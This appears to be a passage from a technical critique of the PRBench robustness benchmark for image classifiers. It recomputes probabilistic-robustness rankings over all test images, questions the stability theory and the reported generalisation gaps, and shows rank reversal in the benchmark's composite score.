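The missing images are probably harder than average. An image that one model misclassifies without noise often resembles another class, and a model that classifies it correctly may do so by such a small margin that noise can change the result. A training method that lowers clean accuracy drops such images from its own PR test, which can raise its score.

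Suppose a test set has 80 easy images, 15 hard ones and 5 that no model gets right. Model A classifies the easy and hard images correctly. Noise never changes its predictions on the easy ones but causes errors on the hard ones 20% of the time. Model B gets only the easy images right and is equally stable on them. If we count only the images each model classifies correctly, A's PR is (80 + 15 × 0.8)/95, or 96.8%, and B's is 100%. B scores higher, although A does at least as well on every image. Over all 100 images, A scores 92% and B scores 80%.

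AR would have the same problem if it left out images that the model misclassifies before the attack. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, CLP, TRADES and ALP have almost the same AR over all images: 49.05%, 48.99% and 48.41%. Without those misclassified images, ALP would lead with 65.4%, ahead of CLP with 60.2% and TRADES with 58.8%, because its clean accuracy is only 73.98%, which gives it the smallest denominator.

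### Converting one figure into the other

Let a be clean accuracy, written as a fraction. If every image that the model misclassifies without noise counts as zero, then

$$PR_{all} = a \times PR_{correct}$$

The sum of the individual PRs is the same on both sides, but it is divided by a different number of images. For the PGD-trained network at radius 0.03, this gives 0.8383 × 99.63% = 83.52%. ProbAcc converts in the same way, and dividing by *a* reverses the conversion. The formula also applies to AR, where it is exact because an image misclassified without any perturbation has already failed.

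For PR, the product leaves something out. Noise occasionally pushes a misclassified image back to the right label. With r as the average probability of a correct prediction under noise on images that are wrong without it, the full accounting is

$$\text{accuracy under noise} = a \times PR_{correct} + (1-a) \times r$$

The product sets r to zero. Robey and colleagues report accuracy under noise over all test images, so their figures include r, which was large in one case. Their SVHN network trained with single-step FGSM had a clean accuracy of 80.69% but an accuracy of 85.55% under noise. Images it classified correctly without noise can account for at most 80.69 points of that, so at least 4.86 points must come from the other 19.31% of images. The network therefore classified those images correctly under noise at least a quarter of the time. In their other results, accuracy under noise never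 exceeds clean accuracy by more than 0.31 points. This suggests that r is usually small but doesn't prove it, because errors that noise causes on other images can hide the corrections.

### The CIFAR-10 ranking over all images

The next table shows PRBench's results for ResNet-18 under uniform noise after the conversion. All values are percentages, and images that the model misclassifies without noise count as zero. A dash means we cannot calculate the value because the paper does not report the required ProbAcc.

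| Method | Clean accuracy | PR, 0.03 | PR, 0.08 | PR, 0.10 | PR, 0.12 | ProbAcc(0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.85 | 92.61 | 72.27 | 58.48 | 44.65 | 85.19 |
| Corruption, uniform | 94.17 | 93.34 | 85.62 | 77.52 | 66.37 | 89.37 |
| Corruption, Gaussian | 93.32 | 92.77 | 89.79 | 85.99 | 79.62 | – |
| CVaR | 89.91 | 88.71 | 78.90 | 70.69 | 61.38 | 83.22 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 86.07 | 84.74 | 83.77 | 82.43 | 84.83 |
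| PGD | 83.83 | 83.52 | 82.06 | 80.97 | 79.51 | 82.16 |
| TRADES | 83.34 | 82.96 | 81.46 | 80.28 | 78.80 | 81.86 |
| MART | 82.26 | 81.90 | 80.12 | 78.90 | 77.27 | 80.65 |
| ALP | 73.98 | 73.44 | 71.56 | 70.40 | 68.98 | 72.39 |
| CLP | 81.47 | 81.09 | 79.52 | 78.45 | 77.02 | 79.74 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55 | 87.23 | 85.68 | 84.52 | 82.93 | 85.92 |

At the training radius, counting all test images instead of only the correctly classified ones nearly reverses the ranking. Standard training moves from last place to third, behind the two kinds of corruption training and ahead of every adversarial method. Given 1,000 test images with random noise of this strength, the standard network classifies about 926 correctly and the PGD-trained network about 835, not counting any images that are misclassified without the noise but classified correctly with it.

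Zhang and colleagues' claim that adversarial training gives PR "for free" holds for images that the model already classifies correctly. But over all images at radius 0.03, the six adversarial methods and AT-PR each have a lower PR than a network with no robustness training.

Standard training falls 7.4 points short of a perfect score, with 5.15 points lost to clean errors and 2.24 to noise. PGD training loses 16.17 points to clean errors and only 0.31 to noise. It removes most of the errors that noise causes but adds far more errors that occur without noise.

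As noise gets stronger, the errors it causes matter more, and the adversarial methods catch up. At radius 0.12, KL-PGD and AT-PR lead because they combine stable predictions with higher clean accuracy than the other adversarial methods. Which of the two ranks higher also depends on which images are counted. At all four radii, AT-PR has the higher PR over correctly classified images, while KL-PGD has the higher PR over the whole test set.

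### PGD against Gaussian corruption training

PGD and corruption training with Gaussian noise make the clearest test case, since PGD is the standard adversarial method and Gaussian noise was the stronger of the two kinds of corruption training in the table. The next table compares them under uniform and Gaussian test noise, ordered by standard deviation. For Gaussian noise, the standard deviation is calculated assuming that values beyond the radius are moved back to it, as PRBench's results suggest.

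| Test noise and radius | Standard deviation, grey levels | Corruption, correct images | PGD, correct images | Corruption, all images | PGD, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0.03 | 4.4 | 99.41 | 99.63 | 92.77 | 83.52 |
| Gaussian, 0.03 | 5.5 | 99.23 | 99.48 | 92.60 | 83.39 |
| Uniform, 0.08 | 11.8 | 96.22 | 97.89 | 89.79 | 82.06 |
| Gaussian, 0.08 | 14.7 | 92.23 | 96.68 | 86.07 | 81.05 |
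| Uniform, 0.10 | 14.7 | 92.14 | 96.59 | 85.99 | 80.97 |
| Uniform, 0.12 | 17.7 | 85.32 | 94.85 | 79.62 | 79.51 |
| Gaussian, 0.10 | 18.3 | 83.42 | 94.50 | 77.85 | 79.22 |
| Gaussian, 0.12 | 22.0 | 70.46 | 91.54 | 65.75 | 76.74 |

When only correctly classified images count, PGD scores higher in every row. When all images count, corruption training starts more than nine points ahead and stays ahead until the standard deviation of the noise reaches about 18 grey levels, where the two methods tie. PGD's lead then grows quickly. At radius 0.10, which method scores higher depends on the type of test noise, because the Gaussian noise is stronger than the other type. The noise strength at which they tie may differ on other datasets and networks.

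PGD's PR over all images cannot exceed its clean accuracy, 83.83%. Corruption training exceeds that figure when its PR over correctly classified images is above 83.83/93.32, or 89.8%. This is true in the first five rows, so PGD would score lower there even if noise never caused an error.

Corrections by noise could let PGD catch up only where the scores are close. At uniform radius 0.03, noise would have to correct 57% of PGD's predictions on misclassified images and none of corruption training's. That is implausible, because the PGD network's predictions barely change under noise. At uniform radius 0.12, correcting 1% of those PGD predictions would put PGD ahead. The 0.11-point difference at that radius is also well within the sampling error for 10,000 images, so it doesn't show that either method is better.

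When each network is scored only on the images it classifies correctly, part of PGD's lead may come from having an easier test. The corruption-trained network gets at least 949 images right that the PGD-trained network gets wrong, and PGD's score leaves these out. Uniform noise of radius 0.08 causes errors in the corruption-trained network equivalent to 353 images, and noise of radius 0.10 causes the equivalent of 733. All of these errors could fall on images that PGD's score leaves out. At radius 0.12 the total is 1,370, which is more than 949, so some of PGD's lead is probably real on the images that both networks classify correctly. Comparing the networks on those images would settle this, but it requires image-by-image results rather than averages.

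### The dispute over ProbAcc

Zhang and colleagues regard the inclusion of misclassified images as a flaw in earlier work. They examined the code for CVaR training and report a "potential evaluation inconsistency" because its ProbAcc calculation includes images that the model gets wrong without noise. They describe their own narrower count as a correction. They argue that a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer under noise is "robustly wrong" and should get no credit for it.

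The argument is not decisive, because the formula that Robey and colleagues print for the earlier ProbAcc gives no credit for stable wrong answers. It compares each prediction under noise with the true label, so an image that stays wrong fails the test. Their published scores fit the formula, since every ProbAcc in their three results tables is lower than the same model's clean accuracy. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, for example, has a clean accuracy of 84.38% and a ProbAcc(0.1) of 83.18%. Its predictions hardly change under noise, so its ProbAcc would probably have been well above 90% if stable wrong answers had counted as successes. Anyone who intends to reuse their public code can check that it follows the formula.

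Zhang and colleagues therefore probably changed a definition rather than fixed a bug. They cite two other papers in support. In one, Zaitang Li, Pin-Yu Chen and Tsung-Yi Ho write that for a wrongly classified sample "the robustness should be 0". But that is a reason to keep the image and score it zero, as the earlier formula normally does, rather than leave it out. In the other, Chen and Lee require an adversarial example to start from an image that the model classifies correctly. That rule is sensible for counting successful attacks, since an attacker deserves no credit for an error that was already there, but it doesn't determine which images belong in an average.

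Converting the scores also resolves most of the apparent conflict between the two studies over CVaR and PGD. The table shows ProbAcc(0.01) on CIFAR-10 both ways. For Robey and colleagues, the last column is their score divided by clean accuracy. This assumes that almost no images are misclassified without noise but classified correctly under at least 99% of perturbations.

| Study and method | Clean accuracy | ProbAcc(0.01), all images | ProbAcc(0.01), correct images |
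|---|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues, CVaR | 93.82 | 88.55 | 94.4 |
| Robey and colleagues, PGD | 84.38 | 82.32 | 97.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, CVaR | 89.91 | 83.22 | 92.56 |
| Zhang and colleagues, PGD | 83.83 | 82.16 | 98.01 |

In both studies, CVaR scores higher than PGD when all images are counted, and PGD scores higher when only correctly classified images are counted. The studies' PGD scores differ by at most half a point, but CVaR's lead on all images falls from 6.2 points in the earlier study to 1.1 in the later one, mostly because the later study's CVaR network has lower clean accuracy.

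### Which images to count

PR over correctly classified images measures how often noise spoils a prediction that was right. It suits a factory that has already checked that its classifier recognises every part in good light, and now wants to know whether a noisier camera would cause mistakes. It also separates errors caused by noise from errors the model makes anyway, which helps diagnose why a model fails.

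Someone choosing between training methods usually needs to count errors on clean images, because the model's users will also show it images that it gets wrong without noise. The main figure for ranking methods should therefore be PR over all images, with misclassified images scored as zero. These images add nothing to the numerator but still count in the denominator, which also meets the objection about robustly wrong answers. Another advantage is that this figure uses the same images as AR.

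Papers should report clean accuracy alongside either PR figure. A model with a PR of 83.5% over all images could make many errors on clean images but have stable predictions under noise, or it could make few clean errors but have predictions that noise often changes. These problems call for different remedies. Clean accuracy also lets a reader convert either PR figure into the other.

The noise test is also worth running on the misclassified images, so that accuracy under noise can be reported. This adds few forward passes and replaces the assumption that r is zero with a measurement. If every image in use will be noisy, accuracy under noise is the most direct estimate of how often the model will be right. It shouldn't replace PR over all images, because it also counts predictions that are right only because of the noise. A large difference between the two, as in the FGSM network on SVHN,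 is a reason to examine the model before ranking it. The same denominator should apply to training and test images, since the choice also affects the generalisation gap.

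## Measuring the generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is a measure's training value minus its test value. Zhang and colleagues report one gap for AR and one for PR. A small gap isn't always a good sign, because a gap can shrink when results on new images improve or when results on the training images get worse. Its size also depends on when training stops and which images the measure includes.

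### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

Adversarial training characteristically suffers from robust overfitting, in which robustness on the training images keeps rising late in training while robustness on test images falls. Rice, Wong and Kolter drew attention to the problem in 2020. According to *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), they found that the decline begins shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and continues with further training. Explicit regularisation and data augmentation, the usual remedies for overfitting, did no better than early stopping, which uses the model as it was before the decline.

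Robust overfitting also depends on the size of the perturbations used in training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares training on CIFAR-10 at radii of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. Overfitting is more severe at the larger radii and fairly mild at 2/255. Most comparisons, including PRBench, use a training radius of 8/255.

Researchers haven't settled on a cause of the gap. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites studies that attribute it to sharp loss landscapes, where a small change in the parameters raises the loss steeply, and to memorisation of training images that the model cannot classify robustly. Other work attributes it to label noise or too little data. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites results showing that robust learning can need far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even in simple models of the data. It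 also lists newer explanations based on stability and on how training unfolds.

There are now more remedies than in 2020, including newer kinds of data augmentation, methods that flatten the loss landscape, and averaging the parameters from several points in training. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* describes early stopping and weight averaging as only partial solutions. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* builds on a method that trains against the worst data distribution near the training data. That method still overfits, mainly because it ignores the statistical error in a finite training set, so the paper adds protection against this error.

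The first problem in comparing methods is choosing which checkpoint (saved copy of the model) to evaluate. Suppose AR is 58% on training images and 52% on test images just after the first learning-rate cut, and 75% and 48% at the end of training. The gap grows from 6 points to 27 within a single run.

Most PRBench runs continue for 25 epochs after the first learning-rate cut, long enough for robust overfitting to develop. The paper gives no rule for choosing a checkpoint. If Zhang and colleagues evaluated the final epoch, their AR gaps for adversarial training include a decline that early stopping would have avoided.

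One odd result suggests that something of this kind affects the figures. On SVHN and TinyImageNet, ALP's penalty has so little weight that its printed loss is almost the same as PGD's, so the two methods should have similar gaps. These are their results with a ResNet-18 under 20-step PGD, in percent, with training AR calculated as test AR plus the reported gap:

| Dataset | Method | Training AR | Test AR | Gap |
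|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | PGD | 78.94 | 45.88 | 33.06 |
| SVHN | ALP | 69.77 | 54.50 | 15.27 |
| TinyImageNet | PGD | 48.21 | 20.03 | 28.18 |
| TinyImageNet | ALP | 41.74 | 24.09 | 17.65 |

ALP does worse on the training images and better on the test images, as an earlier checkpoint would. This doesn't prove that the checkpoints differed. The code may compare logits, as ALP's name suggests, in which case even a small weight could matter. But until somebody rules out a difference in checkpoints, these gaps are weak evidence about the training methods.

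### The theory behind PRBench's explanation

Zhang and colleagues explain the gaps with uniform stability. A training procedure is uniformly stable at level ε if replacing a single image in any training set changes the trained model's expected loss on any image by at most ε. Hardt, Recht and Singer proved in 2016 that the expected generalisation gap is then at most ε. Intuitively, a model can do much better on its training images than on new ones only if individual training images influence it strongly.

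The proof derives ε by bounding the distance between the two runs' parameters. The runs are identical until they reach the image that differs, and then their parameters move apart. If the loss is smooth, nearby parameters have similar gradients, so the two runs take similar steps whenever they see the same image.

An adversarial loss isn't smooth in this sense. Two perturbations of an image can be almost equally harmful, and a tiny change in the parameters can make the attack switch from one to the other. The gradient then jumps, although the parameters have hardly moved. Xiao, Fan and colleagues allowed for such jumps in 2022 with a weaker condition, approximate smoothness:

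$$\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta_2)-\nabla_\theta L(\theta_1)\| \le \beta\,\|\theta_2-\theta_1\| + \eta$$

Ordinary smoothness is the case η = 0. Let K be the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the parameters, n the number of training images and T the number of updates. If the step size at update t is at most c/t, the stability proof in PRBench's appendix gives

$$gap \le \frac{1}{n} + \frac{2K^2 + nK\eta}{\beta(n-1)}\,T^{c\beta}$$

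The 2K² term comes from the one image that differs. This term matters less in a larger dataset because that image accounts for a smaller share of the updates. The nKη term comes from the jumps, which can happen on every image, so its contribution doesn't shrink as n grows. Xiao and colleagues concluded that this extra term contributes to robust overfitting.

For PGD training, PRBench gives η = 4bγ + K, where b measures how fast the gradient changes with the pixel values. The bound rises with the radius γ, which fits the finding that robust overfitting is worse at larger radii. The formula is crude when the radius is near zero. At γ = 0, PGD training is the same as standard training and there are no jumps, but the formula still gives η = K.

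### Do risk-based methods avoid the extra term?

Corruption training draws its noise independently of the model's parameters, so updating them does not change the perturbations, and the loss is as smooth as in standard training.

The case for CVaR is weaker. CVaR trains only on losses above a threshold t, so its objective has a kink there. When a small change in the parameters moves a loss across the threshold, that loss's gradient switches on or off. Zhang and colleagues state that the objective is smooth with constant max{K, β}, but their proof shows only that the difference between two gradients is at most max{K, β}, with no factor for the distance between the parameters. For a smooth loss, that difference has to shrink to zero as the parameters come together. A fixed limit allows jumps, which are what η measures. In the appendix, they concede that the updates are smooth only "for most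 of the training process".

Averaging makes the jumps smaller. With 20 samples per image and ρ = 0.1, one loss crossing the threshold changes that image's contribution to the update by at most K/2, and by less with more samples. CVaR may well be more stable than PGD training, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

Even for corruption training, the theory is a plausible explanation and not a prediction. It compares upper limits, and a method with a higher limit can still have a smaller gap. Its assumptions also don't match the experiments:

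- The proof needs a step size that falls as 1/t. PRBench keeps its learning rate at 0.01 for 75 epochs. With batches of 128 images, for example, that is about 29,000 updates on CIFAR-10, so c would have to be at least 290. The main theorem also requires β to be at most 1/c, or about 0.003, which would mean that the gradient hardly changes as the parameters do.
- The proof covers plain gradient descent, while PRBench uses momentum and weight decay.
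- The proof limits the gap in a loss between 0 and 1. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, and PRBench's reported gaps are in accuracy, which jumps when a label changes.

### Does a consistency penalty shrink the gap?

PRBench extends the theory to adversarial training with a squared-distance penalty on the difference between clean and perturbed predictions. Let ν be the largest such difference, λ the weight of the penalty and J the fastest rate at which the network's outputs change with the pixels. The appendix derives

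$$\eta_\lambda = 4b\gamma + \nu K + 12\lambda\gamma\,(\nu^2 b + \nu J K)$$

The main text has 2 instead of 12, but the steps of the proof lead to 12. Zhang and colleagues argue that a well-chosen penalty makes ν small, which can bring η below its value for PGD. They use this to explain why PGD has the largest AR gap of the six adversarial methods on CIFAR-10.

The comparison is uneven because it uses a small ν for penalised training but the full K for PGD. Setting λ = 0 in the same formula gives 4bγ + νK, so PGD also benefits from a small ν. For any given ν, the penalty only raises η, so it helps only if it lowers ν enough to compensate. But the paper defines ν as a maximum over all possible parameters, which training cannot change. The formula also covers only ALP's kind of penalty and loss, not the KL penalties in TRADES and MART or the clean cross-entropy in CLP.

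The measured gaps give some evidence that adding a penalty to the loss shrinks the generalisation gap. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, PGD has an AR gap of 25.02 points, while ALP, which adds a penalty to PGD's loss, has a gap of 8.44. But changing the search can also shrink the gap. KL-PGD has no penalty and differs from PGD only in its search, yet its gap is 14.57 points, smaller than those of CLP (15.32), TRADES (16.12) and MART (17.40), which all have penalties. With a VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, even PGD has a smaller AR gap than MART, at 15.65 points compared with 36.30.

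PRBench says CLP has a larger gap than ALP because CLP needs a large λ, but both methods use λ = 1 on CIFAR-10.

### The reported PR gaps use a different denominator

In PRBench's main CIFAR-10 table, PGD has a test PR of 99.63% at the training radius and a PR gap of 11.40 points. Adding them gives a training PR of 111.03%, which is impossible. The sum exceeds 100% for all ten methods in the table, so the gaps cannot have been calculated from the PR figures printed beside them.

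The most likely explanation is that the gap covers all images, while the PR figure covers only those the model classifies correctly without noise. PGD's PR over all test images is 83.52%, and adding the gap of 11.40 points gives a plausible 94.92% on the training images. The next table applies this reading to every method for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with AR under 20-step PGD and PR under uniform noise of radius 0.03, both in percent. The gaps come from PRBench, and each training value is the test value plus the gap.

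| Method | AR, training | AR, test | AR gap | PR over all images, training | PR over all images, test | PR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 98.85 | 92.61 | 6.24 |
| Corruption, uniform | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 98.17 | 93.34 | 4.83 |
| CVaR | 34.58 | 33.45 | 1.13 | 92.61 | 88.71 | 3.90 |
| AT-PR | 73.96 | 46.53 | 27.43 | 97.76 | 86.07 | 11.69 |
| PGD | 74.48 | 49.46 | 25.02 | 94.92 | 83.52 | 11.40 |
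| TRADES | 69.27 | 53.15 | 16.12 | 93.25 | 82.96 | 10.29 |
| MART | 71.24 | 53.84 | 17.40 | 88.74 | 81.90 | 6.84 |
| ALP | 62.52 | 54.08 | 8.44 | 78.70 | 73.44 | 5.26 |
| CLP | 68.66 | 53.34 | 15.32 | 89.14 | 81.09 | 8.05 |
| KL-PGD | 63.00 | 48.43 | 14.57 | 94.51 | 87.23 | 7.28 |

This reading isn't exact everywhere, so the implied training values are estimates. For a ResNet-18 on SVHN, it implies a training PR of 100.5% with PGD training and 100.8% with uniform corruption training. Zhang and colleagues may have computed the gaps in a separate evaluation or on a sample of the images, which would explain these small excesses over 100%.

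If the reading is right, we can learn very little about noise from PGD's PR gap. PR over all images cannot exceed clean accuracy, so PGD's clean accuracy on the training images must be at least 94.92%. It is 83.83% on the test images, so the gap in clean accuracy is at least 11.09 points, nearly as large as the whole PR gap.

Counting only correctly classified images would reverse the comparison with standard training. PGD's test PR is 99.63% on this measure, so its gap could be at most 0.37 points. Standard training's test PR is 97.64%, and its training PR would be at least the 98.85% in the table, so its gap would be at least 1.21 points. PGD's gap would therefore be less than a third of standard training's, instead of nearly twice as large.

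### A small gap can mean failure

Standard training has an AR gap of zero, the best possible, because the attack succeeds on every training and test image. Uniform corruption training has a gap of 0.04 points because the attack succeeds on nearly every image. Neither gap is evidence of good generalisation, since these models have little or no adversarial robustness to generalise.

CVaR's AR gap is only 1.13 points under 20-step PGD, which the model resists on about a third of both the training and test images. AutoAttack reduces its test AR to zero, so the small gap shows that PGD fails to find harmful perturbations about as often on test images as on training images. To avoid mistaking this for robustness, an evaluator should compute the AR gap with the same strong attack used for the main AR figure.

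The PR gap can also be small because PR itself is low. For a ResNet-18 with standard training on CINIC-10, the gap falls from 2.76 to 0.10, 0.00 and 0.00 points as the radius rises from 0.03 to 0.12, while PR over correctly classified test images drops from 66.83% to 1.31%. At the largest radius, PGD training gives a gap of 14.21 points but a PR of 89.07%. Ranking the two by gap would favour standard training despite its much lower PR.

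### Do risk-based methods consistently have smaller gaps?

Zhang and colleagues write that risk-based methods consistently have smaller gaps than adversarial training. This is mostly true when the adversarial method is PGD. At the smallest test radius, uniform corruption training has a smaller PR gap than PGD in 18 of PRBench's 20 combinations of dataset and network. The exceptions are MNIST and VGG-19 on CIFAR-100.

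The claim often fails when tested against all six adversarial methods. In at least nine of the 15 combinations with convolutional networks, some adversarial method has a smaller PR gap than uniform corruption training, and ALP does in eight of those nine. The claim holds for all five transformers, but PRBench didn't train any of them with ALP. On MNIST, all six adversarial methods have smaller gaps than both corruption training and CVaR. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the claim holds at radius 0.03, but at 0.08 ALP has a smaller gap (5.93 points) than uniform corruption training (6.24 points).

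Some of the differences are large. The table gives examples at the smallest test radius. PR is over all images, in percent, and the training values are again calculated from the gaps.

| Dataset and network | Method | PR, training | PR, test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | Corruption, uniform | 96.80 | 69.62 | 27.18 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | PGD | 64.08 | 48.44 | 15.64 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Corruption, uniform | 97.59 | 72.75 | 24.84 |
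| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ALP | 46.99 | 43.34 | 3.65 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | Corruption, uniform | 98.80 | 64.01 | 34.79 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | ALP | 79.55 | 47.15 | 32.40 |
| MNIST, four-layer network | Corruption, uniform | 99.86 | 99.18 | 0.68 |
| MNIST, four-layer network | TRADES | 98.37 | 98.34 | 0.03 |

These cases show that "consistently" is wrong, but they don't show that the adversarial methods generalise better in any useful sense. In every pair, corruption training has the larger gap and the higher PR on test images. ALP's gap on CIFAR-100 is only 3.65 points because the model underfits, and under noise it classifies fewer than half of its training images correctly. Someone who wanted a robust classifier would still prefer the model with the gap of 24.84 points.

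AT-PR's gaps are also less predictable than PRBench suggests. Zhang and colleagues expect them to be close to PGD's, because AT-PR trains on examples that PGD finds. They estimate that for about 90% of images, the widest misclassified region also contains the highest loss, so the loss surface is much the same for both methods. The gaps are close on CIFAR-10, but with the VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, AT-PR's PR gap is 35.33 points, more than twice PGD's 15.64. AT-PR's implied training PR is about 97% in that case, so most of the difference comes from how well each model fits the training images.

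### How to report a gap

The training and test values should appear together, with the gap beside them. Readers can tell from "94.9% on training images, 83.5% on test images" whether a model overfits, underfits or fails on both sets, but they can't tell from "11.4 points" alone. Test values should decide the ranking when they differ. The gap helps explain how methods with similar test values reached them.

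The training and test values need the same attack, noise, radius and denominator. For PR, the denominator should be all images. Comparing clean accuracy on the two sets shows how much of the gap exists without noise. The evaluator should also test the training images without the random crops and flips often used in training, since those changes can make the training images harder than the test images.

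Every method must use the same rule for choosing a checkpoint. A sensible rule is to set aside some training images, measure robustness on them after each epoch, and keep the checkpoint with the best result. CINIC-10 and TinyImageNet already have separate validation sets that can be used instead. Choosing the checkpoint by its test score would inflate the test result. The best epoch for AR may not be the best for PR, so the rule must specify which measure it uses. Reporting results from the final epoch as well would show how much robust overfitting occurs with each method and how much of the generalisation gap early stopping removes.

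## Choosing a method from several measures

Usually no method comes first on all of clean accuracy, AR, PR, generalisation gaps and training time. Zhang and colleagues combine these measures into a single number, the composite robustness score. This is convenient for a leaderboard, but the ranking depends on weights implicit in the formula, and removing the last-place method can even change the order of the others.

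### How the composite score works

The score combines seven measures: clean accuracy, AR under 20-step PGD, PR at radius 0.08, ProbAcc(0.05), the AR gap, the PR gap at radius 0.08, and training time per epoch. These have different units and ranges, so PRBench first applies min-max normalisation to each measure x:

$$s = \frac{x - x_{min}}{x_{max} - x_{min}}$$

The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values among the methods compared. For the gaps and training time, where lower is better, PRBench uses 1 − s, so the best method on each measure gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The composite is a weighted sum, so the highest possible score is 7 when every measure has a weight of 1. The formula is common; *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that analyse tabular data, also uses it to build its leaderboard.

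Zhang and colleagues report that adversarial training methods consistently rank highest across all datasets and networks when the measures are weighted equally. Their leaderboard also plots scores under other weights, since AR may matter most in a safety-critical application and clean accuracy in a consumer product. But the paper's written conclusion concerns equal weights.

The paper doesn't specify whether the minimum and maximum come from each dataset and network separately or from all the models together, and the choice greatly changes the effect of training time. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, PGD takes 27 seconds per epoch longer than corruption training. This difference lowers PGD's score by 0.17 points if the minimum and maximum come from that group of models, but by only 0.02 if they come from all the models, because the slowest run, a ViT-Large trained with CLP, takes 1,124 seconds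 per epoch.

### The score on CIFAR-10

All seven measures are available for ten methods with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but not for Gaussian corruption training. The table uses the PRBench results given earlier to show how four of the ten methods get their points under equal weights. The totals come from unrounded values.

| Measure | Range over ten methods | KL-PGD | Corruption, uniform | PGD | Standard training |
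|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73.98 to 94.85% | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| AR, PGD-20 | 0 to 54.08% | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| PR, 0.08 | 76.19 to 98.13% | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| ProbAcc(0.05) | 93.48 to 98.82% | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| AR gap | 0 to 27.43 points | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| PR gap, 0.08 | 3.98 to 11.81 points | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Training time | 3 to 160 s per epoch | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
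| Total | | 5.44 | 5.01 | 4.38 | 4.00 |

KL-PGD ranks first, which fits the published result, but uniform corruption training ranks fourth of the ten methods, ahead of CLP, TRADES and PGD. The claim that adversarial methods rank highest is therefore more accurate for the aggregate results than for this dataset and network.

Changing the weights can change which method ranks first. Uniform corruption training overtakes KL-PGD if clean accuracy counts three times as much as each of the other measures. MART overtakes KL-PGD if AR instead counts about four times as much as each of the others.

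### Removing the last-placed method changes the order

AT-PR has the lowest score of the ten, 3.45. Leaving it out should not affect a choice among the other nine. The next table shows the equal-weight score recomputed without AT-PR, and then without both AT-PR and CVaR.

| Method | All ten methods | Without AT-PR | Without AT-PR and CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PGD | 5.44 | 5.11 | 4.80 |
| MART | 5.14 | 4.86 | 4.61 |
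| ALP | 5.07 | 4.68 | 4.25 |
| Corruption, uniform | 5.01 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| CLP | 4.99 | 4.55 | 4.12 |
| TRADES | 4.86 | 4.50 | 4.22 |
| CVaR | 4.80 | 4.17 | – |
| PGD | 4.38 | 3.92 | 3.57 |
| Standard training | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| AT-PR | 3.45 | – | – |

Removing a method from the comparison can change how the others rank, even though their models stay the same. Without AT-PR, uniform corruption training rises from fourth to second, and standard training overtakes PGD. Without both AT-PR and CVaR, uniform corruption training ranks first.

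The reason is clearest from the difference between the scores of two methods i and j. Let w be a measure's weight and R its range, the maximum minus the minimum. For measures where higher is better,

$$S_i - S_j = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{R_k}\,(x_{ik} - x_{jk})$$

with the sign reversed for the gaps and training time. The effective weight of a measure is w/R, and R depends on whichever methods happen to be in the table. AT-PR's 160 seconds per epoch stretch the range of training times to 157 seconds, which makes the other methods look almost equally fast. Without AT-PR, the slowest method is CVaR at 61 seconds and the range is 58, so each second counts 2.7 times as much. PGD loses 0.29 points on time alone. It also loses 0.19 on the two gaps, where it is now the worst method, and gains only 0.03 on PR and ProbAcc.

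Decision theorists call this rank reversal. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) studies it in the analytic hierarchy process, a widely used way to compare options on several criteria, and defines it as a change in ranking after a modification that should not affect the ranking, such as adding or removing an option. Critics regard many such cases as violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a preference between two options should not depend on whether a third is available.

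One partial remedy is to scale each criterion relative to the best option instead of the whole set. This would help here because standard and corruption training are the fastest methods whether or not AT-PR is included. But it doesn't suit the AR gap, because the best value is zero and the other methods' gaps can't be expressed as multiples of zero.

A more reliable remedy is to fix the ends of each scale before looking at the results. For example, accuracy could run from 0 to 100%, and training time from zero to a stated computing budget. Adding or removing a method then can't change another method's score. The evaluator still has to decide how many seconds of training a point of accuracy is worth, but readers can see that decision and disagree with it.

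### Equal weights are not equal

Min-max scaling gives the gap between the best and worst scores the same value on every measure, however small the gap is. Here ProbAcc(0.05) spans 5.34 points and AR spans 54.08, so one point of ProbAcc counts as much as about ten points of AR. Probably no user would accept that exchange. Averaging the raw scores has the opposite problem, because it implicitly gives more weight to tasks with more room for improvement, as *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out.

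PRBench also counts noise robustness and the generalisation gap twice. PR and ProbAcc both summarise correct predictions under uniform noise, and their normalised scores differ by less than 0.04 for every method except CVaR, where they differ by 0.15. The generalisation gap is included once for AR and once for PR. Because all seven measures have equal weight, noise robustness and the gap each make up two sevenths of the score, while clean accuracy, AR and time each make up one seventh.

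Weighting the five topics equally, by averaging the two measures within each pair, moves ALP from third place to sixth and TRADES from sixth to third. Leaving out the gaps changes the ranking more, moving PGD from eighth to fourth and uniform corruption training from fourth to eighth. Leaving them out is easier to defend, because a model with no adversarial robustness has none to lose on new images and so gets the best possible score for its AR gap.

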